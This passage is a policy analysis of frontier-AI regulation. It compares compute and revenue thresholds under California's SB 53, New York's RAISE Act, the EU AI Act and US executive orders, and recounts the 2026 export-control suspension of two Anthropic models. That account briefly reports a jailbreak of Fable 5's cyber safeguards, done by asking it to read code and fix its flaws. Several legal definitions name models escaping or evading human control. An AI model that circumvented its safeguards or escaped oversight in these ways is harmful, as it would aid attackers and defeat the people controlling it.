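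SB 53's main duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A start-up with a very capable model and few sales would not have to write a frontier AI framework. Bommasani and colleagues warned about this kind of exemption, although SB 53 applies the revenue test only to companies that have already crossed the compute threshold, so it doesn't cover large companies in unrelated industries. The Legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and that it might then need to pass another law.

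The numbers in these definitions change only if the Legislature passes another bill. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) says the Department updates the law, and others have said the Attorney General can adjust the definitions by regulation, but the statute gives neither of them that power.

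The confusion about the Attorney General probably comes from an earlier draft, which let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. Legislators replaced this power with the department's annual report, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's list of concessions to opponents. They also dropped the independent audits due to start in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

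The department's advice must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These considerations closely match the practical limits that Bommasani and colleagues listed. The department must also align its proposals with any federal definition that is consistent with the purposes of the law. So California kept the expert review but removed the delegated power to act on it. A delay of a year or two in updating a coverage threshold may be tolerable, because a company already covered by the law stays covered if its next model is more dangerous. The greater risk is that a dangerous model from an exempt company would remain outside the law until the Legislature acted.

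### Thresholds that the developer writes

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish and comply with a framework that describes how it sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, and how it reviews those assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy. The law lets the developer choose the level of the thresholds and sets no criterion of its own for moving a model to the next release stage.

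The Legislature did define the harm that the thresholds cover. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. This definition sets how severe the harm must be but not how likely. One developer could accept a one in 1,000 annual chance of such an incident and another no more than one in a million, and both could write frameworks that satisfy SB 53.

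The statute also barely regulates the order of release. "Deploying" a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. This definition separates testers from other users, but the same duty to publish a report applies whether the developer gives access to 50 selected companies, opens a public service or posts the weights for download. Anthropic's launch partners for Mythos Preview used the model to find and fix flaws in software, which looks like deployment under this definition. If so, later releasing the model to the public would not cross another threshold in SB 53 unless Anthropic had substantially modified it.

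### New York's RAISE Act

When Newsom signed SB 53, he called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had already approved a bill closer to SB 1047, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version used the same combination of 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs as SB 1047, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). It would also have barred developers from deploying a model that could create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", as quoted in eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*.

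Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027.

Her objection had some force, since the phrase "unreasonable risk" gave a developer little guidance on what it had to show before a launch. The legislature could have answered it by making the standard more specific. Instead, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) dropped the ban on release, repealing the original text and replacing it with one modelled on California's.

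| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act as amended) |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Large developer | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Same |
| Who writes the risk thresholds | The developer | The developer |
| Advice on changing the law | Department of Technology, every year from 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services, every year from 2028 |
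| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York sets one legal condition for release that California lacks. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. The statement must identify the company, its main owners and its contacts, and the office may ask for more information. Late filing costs $1,000 a day. The condition does not depend on how dangerous the model is.

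The more important difference is that New York gave its new office a general power to make rules. The enacted section, the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026), lets the office adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". The office may also consider extra reporting or publication duties, such as requiring developers to send it their frameworks. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the rulemaking authority broad. Before the amendments, the Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* had criticised the bill for giving executive agencies too much power.

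This power probably does not extend to the thresholds. The 10^26 and $500 million figures are in the statute, and *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that a regulation can usually clarify a statutory definition but not override it. The legislature also told the office to recommend any updates to the law in its annual report, which suggests that the office cannot make those changes itself. A rule imposing the office's own capability thresholds would probably also conflict with the act, which refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer".

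Within these limits, the office could still specify how to count training operations when a company combines several runs. It might also require every developer to report its thresholds and test results in a common format, which would make it much easier to see when one company's threshold for hacking ability is looser than another's. Developers would still choose their own thresholds, but they would have to defend them in direct comparison with other companies' thresholds.

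### What a penalty adds

Suppose a developer's framework commits it not to release a model publicly if the model can complete a simulated attack on a company network, unless certain safeguards are in place. If the developer releases the model without those safeguards, California's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million. Before SB 53, the developer would have risked only its reputation and perhaps a claim that it had misled someone. But the developer can lawfully raise the threshold and then release the model, as long as it follows the new framework and publishes the change, with a justification, within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the justification, and the developer can release the model before the public sees the justification.

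The law therefore requires developers to follow their current rules, whatever those rules are. This has some value. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had weakened their commitments without clear explanation, and a company must now explain any material change to its framework. The duty to comply also means that a company is no longer the only judge of what its framework means. When Anthropic decided in 2026 that the literal reading of its biological threshold did not match the risk it had in mind, it was interpreting a document that had become enforceable. California excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, but not a failure to follow the framework. An Attorney General who preferred the literal reading could have asked a court to decide.

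The same duty gives developers a reason to commit to less, because the state can enforce a precise threshold, while a phrase such as "may consider further safeguards" is almost impossible to violate. SB 1047 dealt with this by requiring each safety protocol to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to check compliance. SB 53 has no equivalent clause. New York asks developers to describe "in detail" how they handle thresholds, which is better, but a detailed description can still leave the important decisions open.

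The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million, the threshold for the main duties, and a smaller share for larger developers. Under SB 1047, the fine for a first harmful violation could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $10 million for a $100 million training run, and the Attorney General could also have sought an injunction. SB 53's enforcement section provides only for civil penalties. A company under commercial pressure might accept the fine, although it could lose customers if it were publicly sued over a broken safety promise.

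Enforcement also depends on detecting breaches. SB 53 protects employees working on catastrophic risk who report violations, and it requires large developers to summarise their risk assessments when they deploy a model. Both measures help, but the independent audits that legislators removed would have checked compliance even if no employee came forward. SB 813, a separate California proposal, would use licensed verifiers for such checks.

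A legislature could solve the timing problem without writing the thresholds itself. It could let a developer tighten a threshold immediately but require it to publish any loosening 60 days before the change takes effect. The Attorney General, rival companies and outside researchers could then respond before a model was released under the weaker rule. Neither California nor New York requires such a delay.

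## The EU AI Act and its adjustable compute threshold

The EU AI Act, like the laws in California and New York, uses training compute to select the models that need the most scrutiny, but unlike them it lets an executive body change the threshold. The European Commission can adopt a new threshold, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council (the member states' governments) objects. As of December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have used this power, and the threshold was still 10^25 operations, the figure the EU's legislators agreed on in 2023.

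### How a model comes to have "systemic risk"

The Act places some duties on the providers, usually the developers, of all general-purpose AI models. These models can perform many tasks, and other companies can build them into their products. The heavier duties, such as assessing and reducing serious risks, apply only to models with "systemic risk". Article 51 determines which models those are, and the European Commission's *Article 51* web page gives the article's text as of 27 July 2026.

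A model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It also has systemic risk if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. In practice the classification works like this:

1. The provider estimates how much compute the model's training will use. Above 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities.
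2. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that the model will cross it.
3. The provider may argue that this particular model poses no systemic risk despite its compute. If the Commission rejects the argument, the heavier duties apply.
4. The Commission can also designate a model that stays below the threshold. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who help to enforce the Act.

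The Commission uses seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act when it considers designating a model. Four concern how the developer built the model: the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output. The other three are the model's results on tests of ability, its reach among businesses in the EU, and its number of registered end users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

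As *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* observes, a model that crosses the EU's compute threshold falls into the category, but a model below the threshold can also be included. California's SB 53 covers only models above its compute threshold. The Commission's power to designate individual models also answers much of Governor Newsom's objection that SB 1047 overlooked small, specialised models. A designated model must still be general-purpose, however, so a narrow biological model might not be covered.

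The capability test compares a model with the most advanced ones, so the standard rises as they improve, while the compute threshold stays at 10^25 operations. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations in late 2026 may be well behind the leading models, but the law would still presume that it has high-impact capabilities unless its provider persuaded the Commission otherwise.

That may be difficult if the provider notifies early. The Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's science service, has published six outside studies to help apply these rules. In one of them, published in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend that the provider first notify when it commits its chips to the final training run. The model does not exist at that point, so nobody can test it, and the provider could only compare its planned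 design with existing models.

Other studies in the collection try to make the remaining criteria usable. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model, since a bias that matters little in an obscure model can do broad damage in a popular one. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommend keeping the most rigorous and costly safety tests for models that pass a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk uses. But according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note put developing the criteria among the lower priorities for the year. Until there are agreed tests, regulators will rely mainly on the compute threshold to identify models with systemic risk.

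### How the Commission can change the number

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds, and to add benchmarks and indicators, when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient. The Commission makes these changes through delegated acts, under the procedure in Article 97.

The Commission first consults experts from the member states. Once it has adopted the delegated act, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. An objection from either one stops the act, but neither can substitute its own threshold. If the Commission adopted a threshold of 10^26 on 1 February 2027, for instance, the change could take effect in early May, or in early August if either asked for more time. It could take effect sooner if both said they would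 not object.

Parliament and the Council granted this power for five years from August 2024. It renews automatically unless one of them opposes renewal, and either can revoke it at any time.

This procedure is fast compared with legislation, but it has not yet produced an update. LexisNexis reported in February 2026 that a review of the compute threshold was among the Commission's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but that it had not committed to doing so. In July, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) amended other parts of the Act, and the Commission's consolidated text marks no change to Article 51. No delegated act on the threshold seems to have followed.

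The threshold is hard to adjust partly because there are reasons both to lower it and to raise it. Erben and colleagues explain that better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. A regulator has reason to raise it if its staff is limited, or if society has learned to defend itself against what older models can do. EU legislators let the Commission move the threshold in either direction, whereas some American proposals would only let it rise.

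Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to cover every model above a certain level of ability has to fall as algorithms improve, while one meant to cover only the leading models has to rise with the size of their training runs. The definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models, which supports the second reading, but a model can still do harm after a better one is developed.

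### How quickly 10^25 became ordinary

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports, using Epoch AI's database, that around 20 models appeared to have crossed 10^25 operations by the end of 2024. No known model had crossed 10^26. The Act had been in force for five months, and the heavier duties would not apply for another seven. In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months.

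The growth of training runs explains much of this. Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, if a threshold is set at the size of the largest run, the largest run will be ten times the threshold about a year and a half later.

They recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 because they think 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They want to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. But a threshold of 10^26 would have covered none at the end of 2024 and, on the median projection in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, would cover far more than 20 by the end of 2028, so it too would soon need replacing.

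A regulator also cannot rely on forecasts to decide when to adjust the threshold. Erben and colleagues projected how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP at three dates up to August 2026, and their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007. That range is too wide for planning how many staff to hire.

They consider tying the threshold to the largest known training run, for example by always setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. This would keep the number current without a political decision. But developers could not be sure whether a planned model would be covered, and a leading company could influence its rivals' duties through what it chose to disclose. They tentatively prefer continuous assessment by a permanent expert body. They also want the regulator to publish the range it expects future thresholds to fall in, so that developers don't discover that the rules have changed halfway through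 a final training run, which usually takes two to six months.

The case for 10^26 depends partly on the Commission's capacity. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff when enforcement began. Still, the Act makes providers do most of the testing, so the Commission does not have to examine every covered model. The problem would be much worse under a law that required government testing before every release, because a threshold that covered too many models would create a queue in which a harmless model might wait behind a dangerous one.

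Raising the threshold would also make the Commission rely more on designation. Suppose a new model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations is very good at hacking. Under today's threshold, its provider must notify the Commission. If the threshold were 10^26, the Commission would often have to find the model itself and justify designating it. Erben and colleagues rely on designation to catch dangerous models that use little compute, but a small team can only designate the models it notices.

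### What counts as training compute

The same model can fall above or below 10^25 depending on how its developer does the sums. Erben and colleagues describe two methods. The first starts from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × training time × share of peak speed achieved

The second starts from the model:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six comes from the two parts of a training step. Running the model on a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. Both figures are well above the EU threshold.

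The choice of method matters more for a model close to the threshold. In a comparison of 23 models, the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and use their geometric mean, the square root of their product. If the model-based estimate were 9 × 10^24 and the hardware-based one 1.26 × 10^25, the mean would be about 1.06 × 10^25, and the Act's presumption would apply.

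Deciding which computation to count toward a model's total is harder. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, includes computation used for activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment. Erben and colleagues propose a more specific rule, under which developers would count computation that directly updates the released model's parameters and computation that creates training material tailored to the model's current state.

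They illustrate the rule with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on that move took about 10^11. A rule that counted only the training updates would miss more than 99% of the computation. The proposed rule also counts the computation used to play the games, because their value as training material depended on how well the program was playing at the time.

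This matters for language models because developers now use more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score. DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on training after the initial phase, a share that Erben and colleagues say they would not have expected a year earlier. The table shows how their rule applies to some common techniques.

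| Computation | What Erben and colleagues would count |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning by self-play | The games and the training updates |
| Imitating a larger "teacher" model | Running the teacher, but not its original training |
| Synthetic data that other models could reuse | Nothing for generating the data |
| Merging several versions of one model | The shared base once, plus each version's extra training |
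| Combining existing models into one with specialised parts | Only the largest of the existing models |
| Abandoned experiments | Nothing |

Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material produced by another model. They acknowledge that this conflicts with Recital 111, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. They would leave it out because developers can store the data and reuse it for other models, much like a human-written dataset, and because outsiders can rarely tell which model produced it. It is also unclear whether, if a developer generates 100 answers and keeps only the best one, the other 99 should count.

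Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 operations on training and another 4 × 10^24 on generating data. The total is 1.2 × 10^25 under the recital and 8 × 10^24 under the proposed rule, so the model exceeds the threshold only under the recital. The body that writes the counting rules can therefore change which models are covered without changing the threshold.

In the EU that body is largely the Commission, which published guidelines in July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act news rules on general purpose AI start applying* (2025) explains that the guidelines are not binding but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The guidelines treat 10^23 operations as a sign that a model able to generate language, images or video is general-purpose. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original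 training compute. For an original trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 2 × 10^25.

The one-third rule spares thousands of small firms that adapt models for their own customers. But compute is a poor guide to what a modification does. As Erben and colleagues say, modest training after the initial phase can greatly improve particular abilities, including some that matter for systemic risk. Someone could make a model much more useful to attackers while staying far below the one-third threshold.

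Guidelines are also easier to revise than the threshold, because Parliament and the Council don't get three months to block them. This is useful for technical questions that change every year. But it lets the Commission narrow or widen the law's coverage with less scrutiny than a delegated act would get, although the EU's courts ultimately decide what the Act means.

### Ways around the threshold

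Pistillo and Villalobos examine four techniques that could give a developer a more capable model without crossing a compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune an existing model extensively, use one model to help train another, enlarge a model it has already trained instead of starting again, or let a finished model compute for longer when it answers. All four have ordinary commercial uses, so a regulator can't assume that a company using them is trying to avoid the law.

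The Act deals with fine-tuning better than the American order that Pistillo and Villalobos compare it with, because it refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training. They find larger gaps where a developer builds on a model that was below the threshold, and where the extra computation happens after training. They recommend adjusting the count for the compute that such techniques save. This is sensible in principle, but they admit that their estimates of the savings come from experiments designed for other purposes, and a precise legal adjustment based on such rough figures would be easy to challenge.

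Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to take computation after training into account, because a developer could otherwise shift computation from training a model to running it. Erben and colleagues would count it only where the developer makes it part of training, as with the games AlphaGo Zero played against itself.

These loopholes let a provider avoid the presumption, but a model that matches the most advanced ones is still classified as having systemic risk, even if its training used 9 × 10^24 operations. The Commission can designate such a model if the provider does not report it, though in practice it would need evidence of what the model can do. Erben and colleagues suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, and protecting employees who report violations. Both measures would help find developers that underreported their compute, and the first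 could also reveal developers that lawfully used less.

### The Code of Practice

The Act requires providers, in general terms, to assess and reduce systemic risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can do this. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, ran the drafting process. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, and more than 1,000 developers, researchers, civil society groups and others took part. Providers can use the Code until European harmonised standards, which are late, are ready to replace it.

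The Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

That chapter applies to models with systemic risk and is the nearest thing in EU law to a rule on advancement. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), each signatory promises to write a Safety and Security Framework, its version of a frontier AI framework, with measurable risk tiers. The company can define the tiers by what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how much harm it might cause. At least one tier must be higher than any its models have reached, and the company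 must estimate when its models will pass the highest tier reached so far.

The company then decides and justifies which risks it will accept. The Code requires it to leave a safety margin, because tests may miss some of what a model can do, new abilities may appear later, and people may get around the safeguards. For instance, a company might set a tier at completing a simulated network attack in 50% of attempts but, to allow for imperfect testing, treat a model as having reached that tier once it succeeds in 30%. The company chooses both figures.

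Signatories may continue with development or release only if they judge the risk acceptable. Otherwise they must act, for example by restricting use, strengthening safeguards or withdrawing the model, and then reassess the risk. Before a model goes on the EU market, they must complete a full assessment and send the AI Office a report covering the risks, tests, safeguards and any external evaluations. They must also finalise the framework at least two weeks before launch and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalising it.

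The Code addresses some weaknesses that Stelling and colleagues found in companies' own frameworks, such as unclear responsibility for major decisions. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must now assign four responsibilities within the company: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Signatories must also review their framework at least once a year and record their reasons for every change to it. But they can still loosen a tier without the AI Office's prior approval.

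The Code includes phased access, a form of staged release, as a safeguard that a company can choose. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* describes Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos as an example of the approach that the Code suggests. A signatory can also promise to run further tests when it widens access, but it chooses when to test and could base those points on time or training compute instead.

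The only fixed release boundary is the moment when a model first goes on the EU market. The Act's definition of that moment covers supplying a model for use in the course of business, even for free, so giving it to 50 selected European companies could already count. A later public release would not cross that boundary again. The signatory would have to repeat its full assessment if the wider release undermined its reasons for accepting the risk or substantially changed how people used the model. A move from 50 vetted companies to everyone would often meet one of these conditions, but the signatory would be the first to judge whether it did.

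### How much the Commission can overrule

The EU's legislators created the category of systemic risk, attached duties to it and set the first compute threshold. Since then, the Commission has held most of the practical power over coverage. It can change the threshold, designate individual models, reject a provider's arguments, and interpret what counts as compute. Developers have much less influence over coverage than over advancement, where they write the tiers and decide how much risk to accept.

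Even on whether to advance a model to the next stage, a European developer's decision is less final than a Californian developer's. Under SB 53, a company can set itself a lax limit on risk and comply by following it. The EU AI Act imposes a separate duty to reduce systemic risk, so the Commission could argue that such a company had broken the law by accepting too much risk.

The Commission has had the power to press that argument since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, 3% is $600 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. The Commission can therefore block a particular release, but the Act does not require its approval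 for every launch.

How firmly it will use them is uncertain. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research group that helped organise an open letter on enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The US government has attacked the EU's digital rules, and President Trump threatened a "very big price" after the Commission announced a fine for Google. A regulator with broad discretion is more exposed to such pressure than one applying a fixed rule, because it has to choose each time whether to act.

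The Commission could raise the threshold to 10^26 by delegated act, but it could not use that power to require 30 days of government testing before any company gets access, or to add a separate stage for downloadable weights. Parliament and the Council would have to pass legislation for these because they would be new obligations.

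## Two US executive orders on frontier models

An American president can change the rules for AI much faster than Congress can, because an executive order needs only the president's signature. In October 2023, President Biden signed an order requiring developers to report on their largest models. President Trump revoked it, and in June 2026 he signed an order setting up a staged release in which government testers get access first, then selected partners, then the public. Congress has never voted on these stages, and developers' participation is officially voluntary.

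### The placeholder of 10^26

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, covered "dual-use foundation models", a category defined mainly by danger. It included large, broadly trained models that performed well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. These tasks included helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, automating the discovery and use of software flaws, and evading human control. Models counted even if they had safeguards against these uses.

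A developer planning a training run can't easily apply such a definition, because it depends on what the finished model will do. Biden therefore told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for coverage and to update them regularly. Until it did, a model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the developer trained it mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. For biology, the lower threshold addressed Governor Newsom's later objection about small, specialised models.

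Companies above the threshold had to report their training plans, their protection of the model weights and their safety test results to the government. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies did not need approval before releasing a model.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that also runs export controls, proposed a permanent rule in September 2024. It would have required quarterly reports and kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. The bureau had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so the placeholder was never replaced. No known model had passed 10^26 operations by the end of 2024, so the main threshold had covered few finished models, if any.

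The threshold in Biden's executive order outlasted the order because legislators in California and New York wrote it into SB 53 and the RAISE Act, respectively. Biden had meant it to apply only until experts chose a better one, which they would keep revising, but both state laws make it a fixed number.

### A classified threshold and a sequence of stages

In the spring of 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", according to an article in Just Security. Trump then called off a signing ceremony for his administration's order in May, a few hours beforehand, over concerns that it would slow American companies. Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days with each model, and the final version cut this to 30. Mondaq (2026) describes the cut as the most significant change in the final version and as a compromise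 between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. Section 3 gave a group of agencies 60 days to write a classified test of cyber capability and a voluntary framework for developers. A model that passes the test's threshold is a "covered frontier model".

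| Step | What the order provides | What the order leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A classified test of cyber ability, with a threshold that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets | Which abilities count, and how a developer could dispute the result |
| Government access | Up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners" | When the 30 days start, and what happens if the government wants longer |
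| Partner access | Developers and the government choose the partners together | How they choose, and how long this stage lasts |
| Public release | No condition | Whether publishing the weights needs extra care |

In the text, the 30 days come before the partner stage, so a developer that followed the whole sequence could wait considerably longer than 30 days before releasing its model to the public. News reports often describe the 30 days as a wait before public release.

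The classified threshold determines which models are covered, but the order sets no criterion for advancing a model to the next stage. A model that scores far above the threshold may be released to partners after 30 days, whatever the testers find. The order also doesn't cover dangers outside computing. It would exclude a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking, though Biden's definition would have covered that model.

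The NSA's director must consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, but makes the final decision on the threshold. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The director can presumably revise the threshold at any time, since the order requires the agencies to "maintain" the test but not to give public notice. The European Commission must wait up to six months for objections before changing its compute threshold, while the NSA could change the American threshold in a day without outsiders knowing.

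Trump's order states that section 3 does not authorise any mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. As another article in Just Security explains, the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without relying on an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress. But a later clause in the order preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the signing.

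### The June suspension

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic under US export controls to cut off access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

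The Commerce Department did not explain its national security concern in detail. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Fable was the version for the general public, with safeguards against cyber misuse. The technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic found that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same work without a jailbreak. It added that if regulators recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak.

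Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert, largely agreed. He told reporters that he had reviewed an analysis of the research by Amazon and found no risks that other public models didn't already present (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, Associated Press). But Amazon is a major backer of Anthropic, and the government has not published its side of the case. Officials might have had other intelligence that they could not share, so an outsider can't tell whether the suspension was a mistake.

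The government restored access in stages, starting with Mythos, the more dangerous of the two models. On 26 June it let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure operators use Mythos again, while Fable, the safer version, stayed offline for several more days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes him citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, and DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks. Accounts differ on how long the suspension lasted because the government lifted the controls after 18 days, but users got access back on 1 July, after 19.

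The government never published the level of risk that had justified the controls or the level at which it would lift them. Anthropic could have learned something about these levels from its negotiations, but a rival with a similar model could not. In the weeks before launch, Anthropic had worked with the US government, AISI and others to attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours, but this cooperation did not protect it from the controls.

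The legal basis was also doubtful. An essay in the Harvard Law Review calls the export regulations "a strained fit". It considers the theory that letting a foreigner use a model counts as an export. One difficulty is that the model's future answers do not exist yet, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has said that potential access to such outputs is not a release. The bureau could in principle have listed the models as controlled items, but a Biden-era rule would have created the category for model weights, and Trump's officials rescinded that rule in May 2025.

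Lutnick's notice stated that "a license is no longer required" to export the models. Anthropic had therefore needed a government licence for 18 days to give foreigners access, and in practice could not serve anyone without one. The licence requirement came from a different law, so it did not contradict the wording of the June order, but it made the order's promise of a voluntary system much less reassuring.

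### GPT-5.6 and Astra

OpenAI had planned an open launch for its next model, GPT-5.6. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on 26 June that the company would begin with a limited preview at the government's request. OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand, and Altman had spoken with Lutnick two days earlier. O'Brien reports that about 20 customers got access and that the Trump administration had approved them. In its announcement, OpenAI described them more mildly as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government".

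OpenAI said GPT-5.6 did not cross the company's own risk threshold. The agencies had not finished their classified test, which was not due for another five weeks. OpenAI justified a phased release by saying that the model was a broad step up in capability and that some risks were uncertain. But the restriction to a small, government-approved group was based on a request rather than a written rule.

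OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a short-term step but objected to making it permanent because it kept the best tools from users, including cyber defenders. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, twelve days after the preview began, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

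The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these events amount to a licensing system with no basis in statute. The government influenced when GPT-5.6 reached the public and who could use it before then. OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen the Commerce Department force a competitor to withdraw two models. The think tank infers that the forced withdrawal explains OpenAI's cooperation. This is plausible, but OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to stay on good terms with the government, such as its contracts with the Defense Department.

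Outsiders know even less about Astra. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that Altman told Axios in September that OpenAI had submitted the model for review and that the process had been "productive". Neither OpenAI nor the government had to publish the result or even confirm that a review had taken place. It isn't clear how long the government had the model, whether it asked for changes, or whether the NSA had designated Astra as covered. OpenAI had rated the model Critical under its own framework, so the classified threshold presumably covered it.

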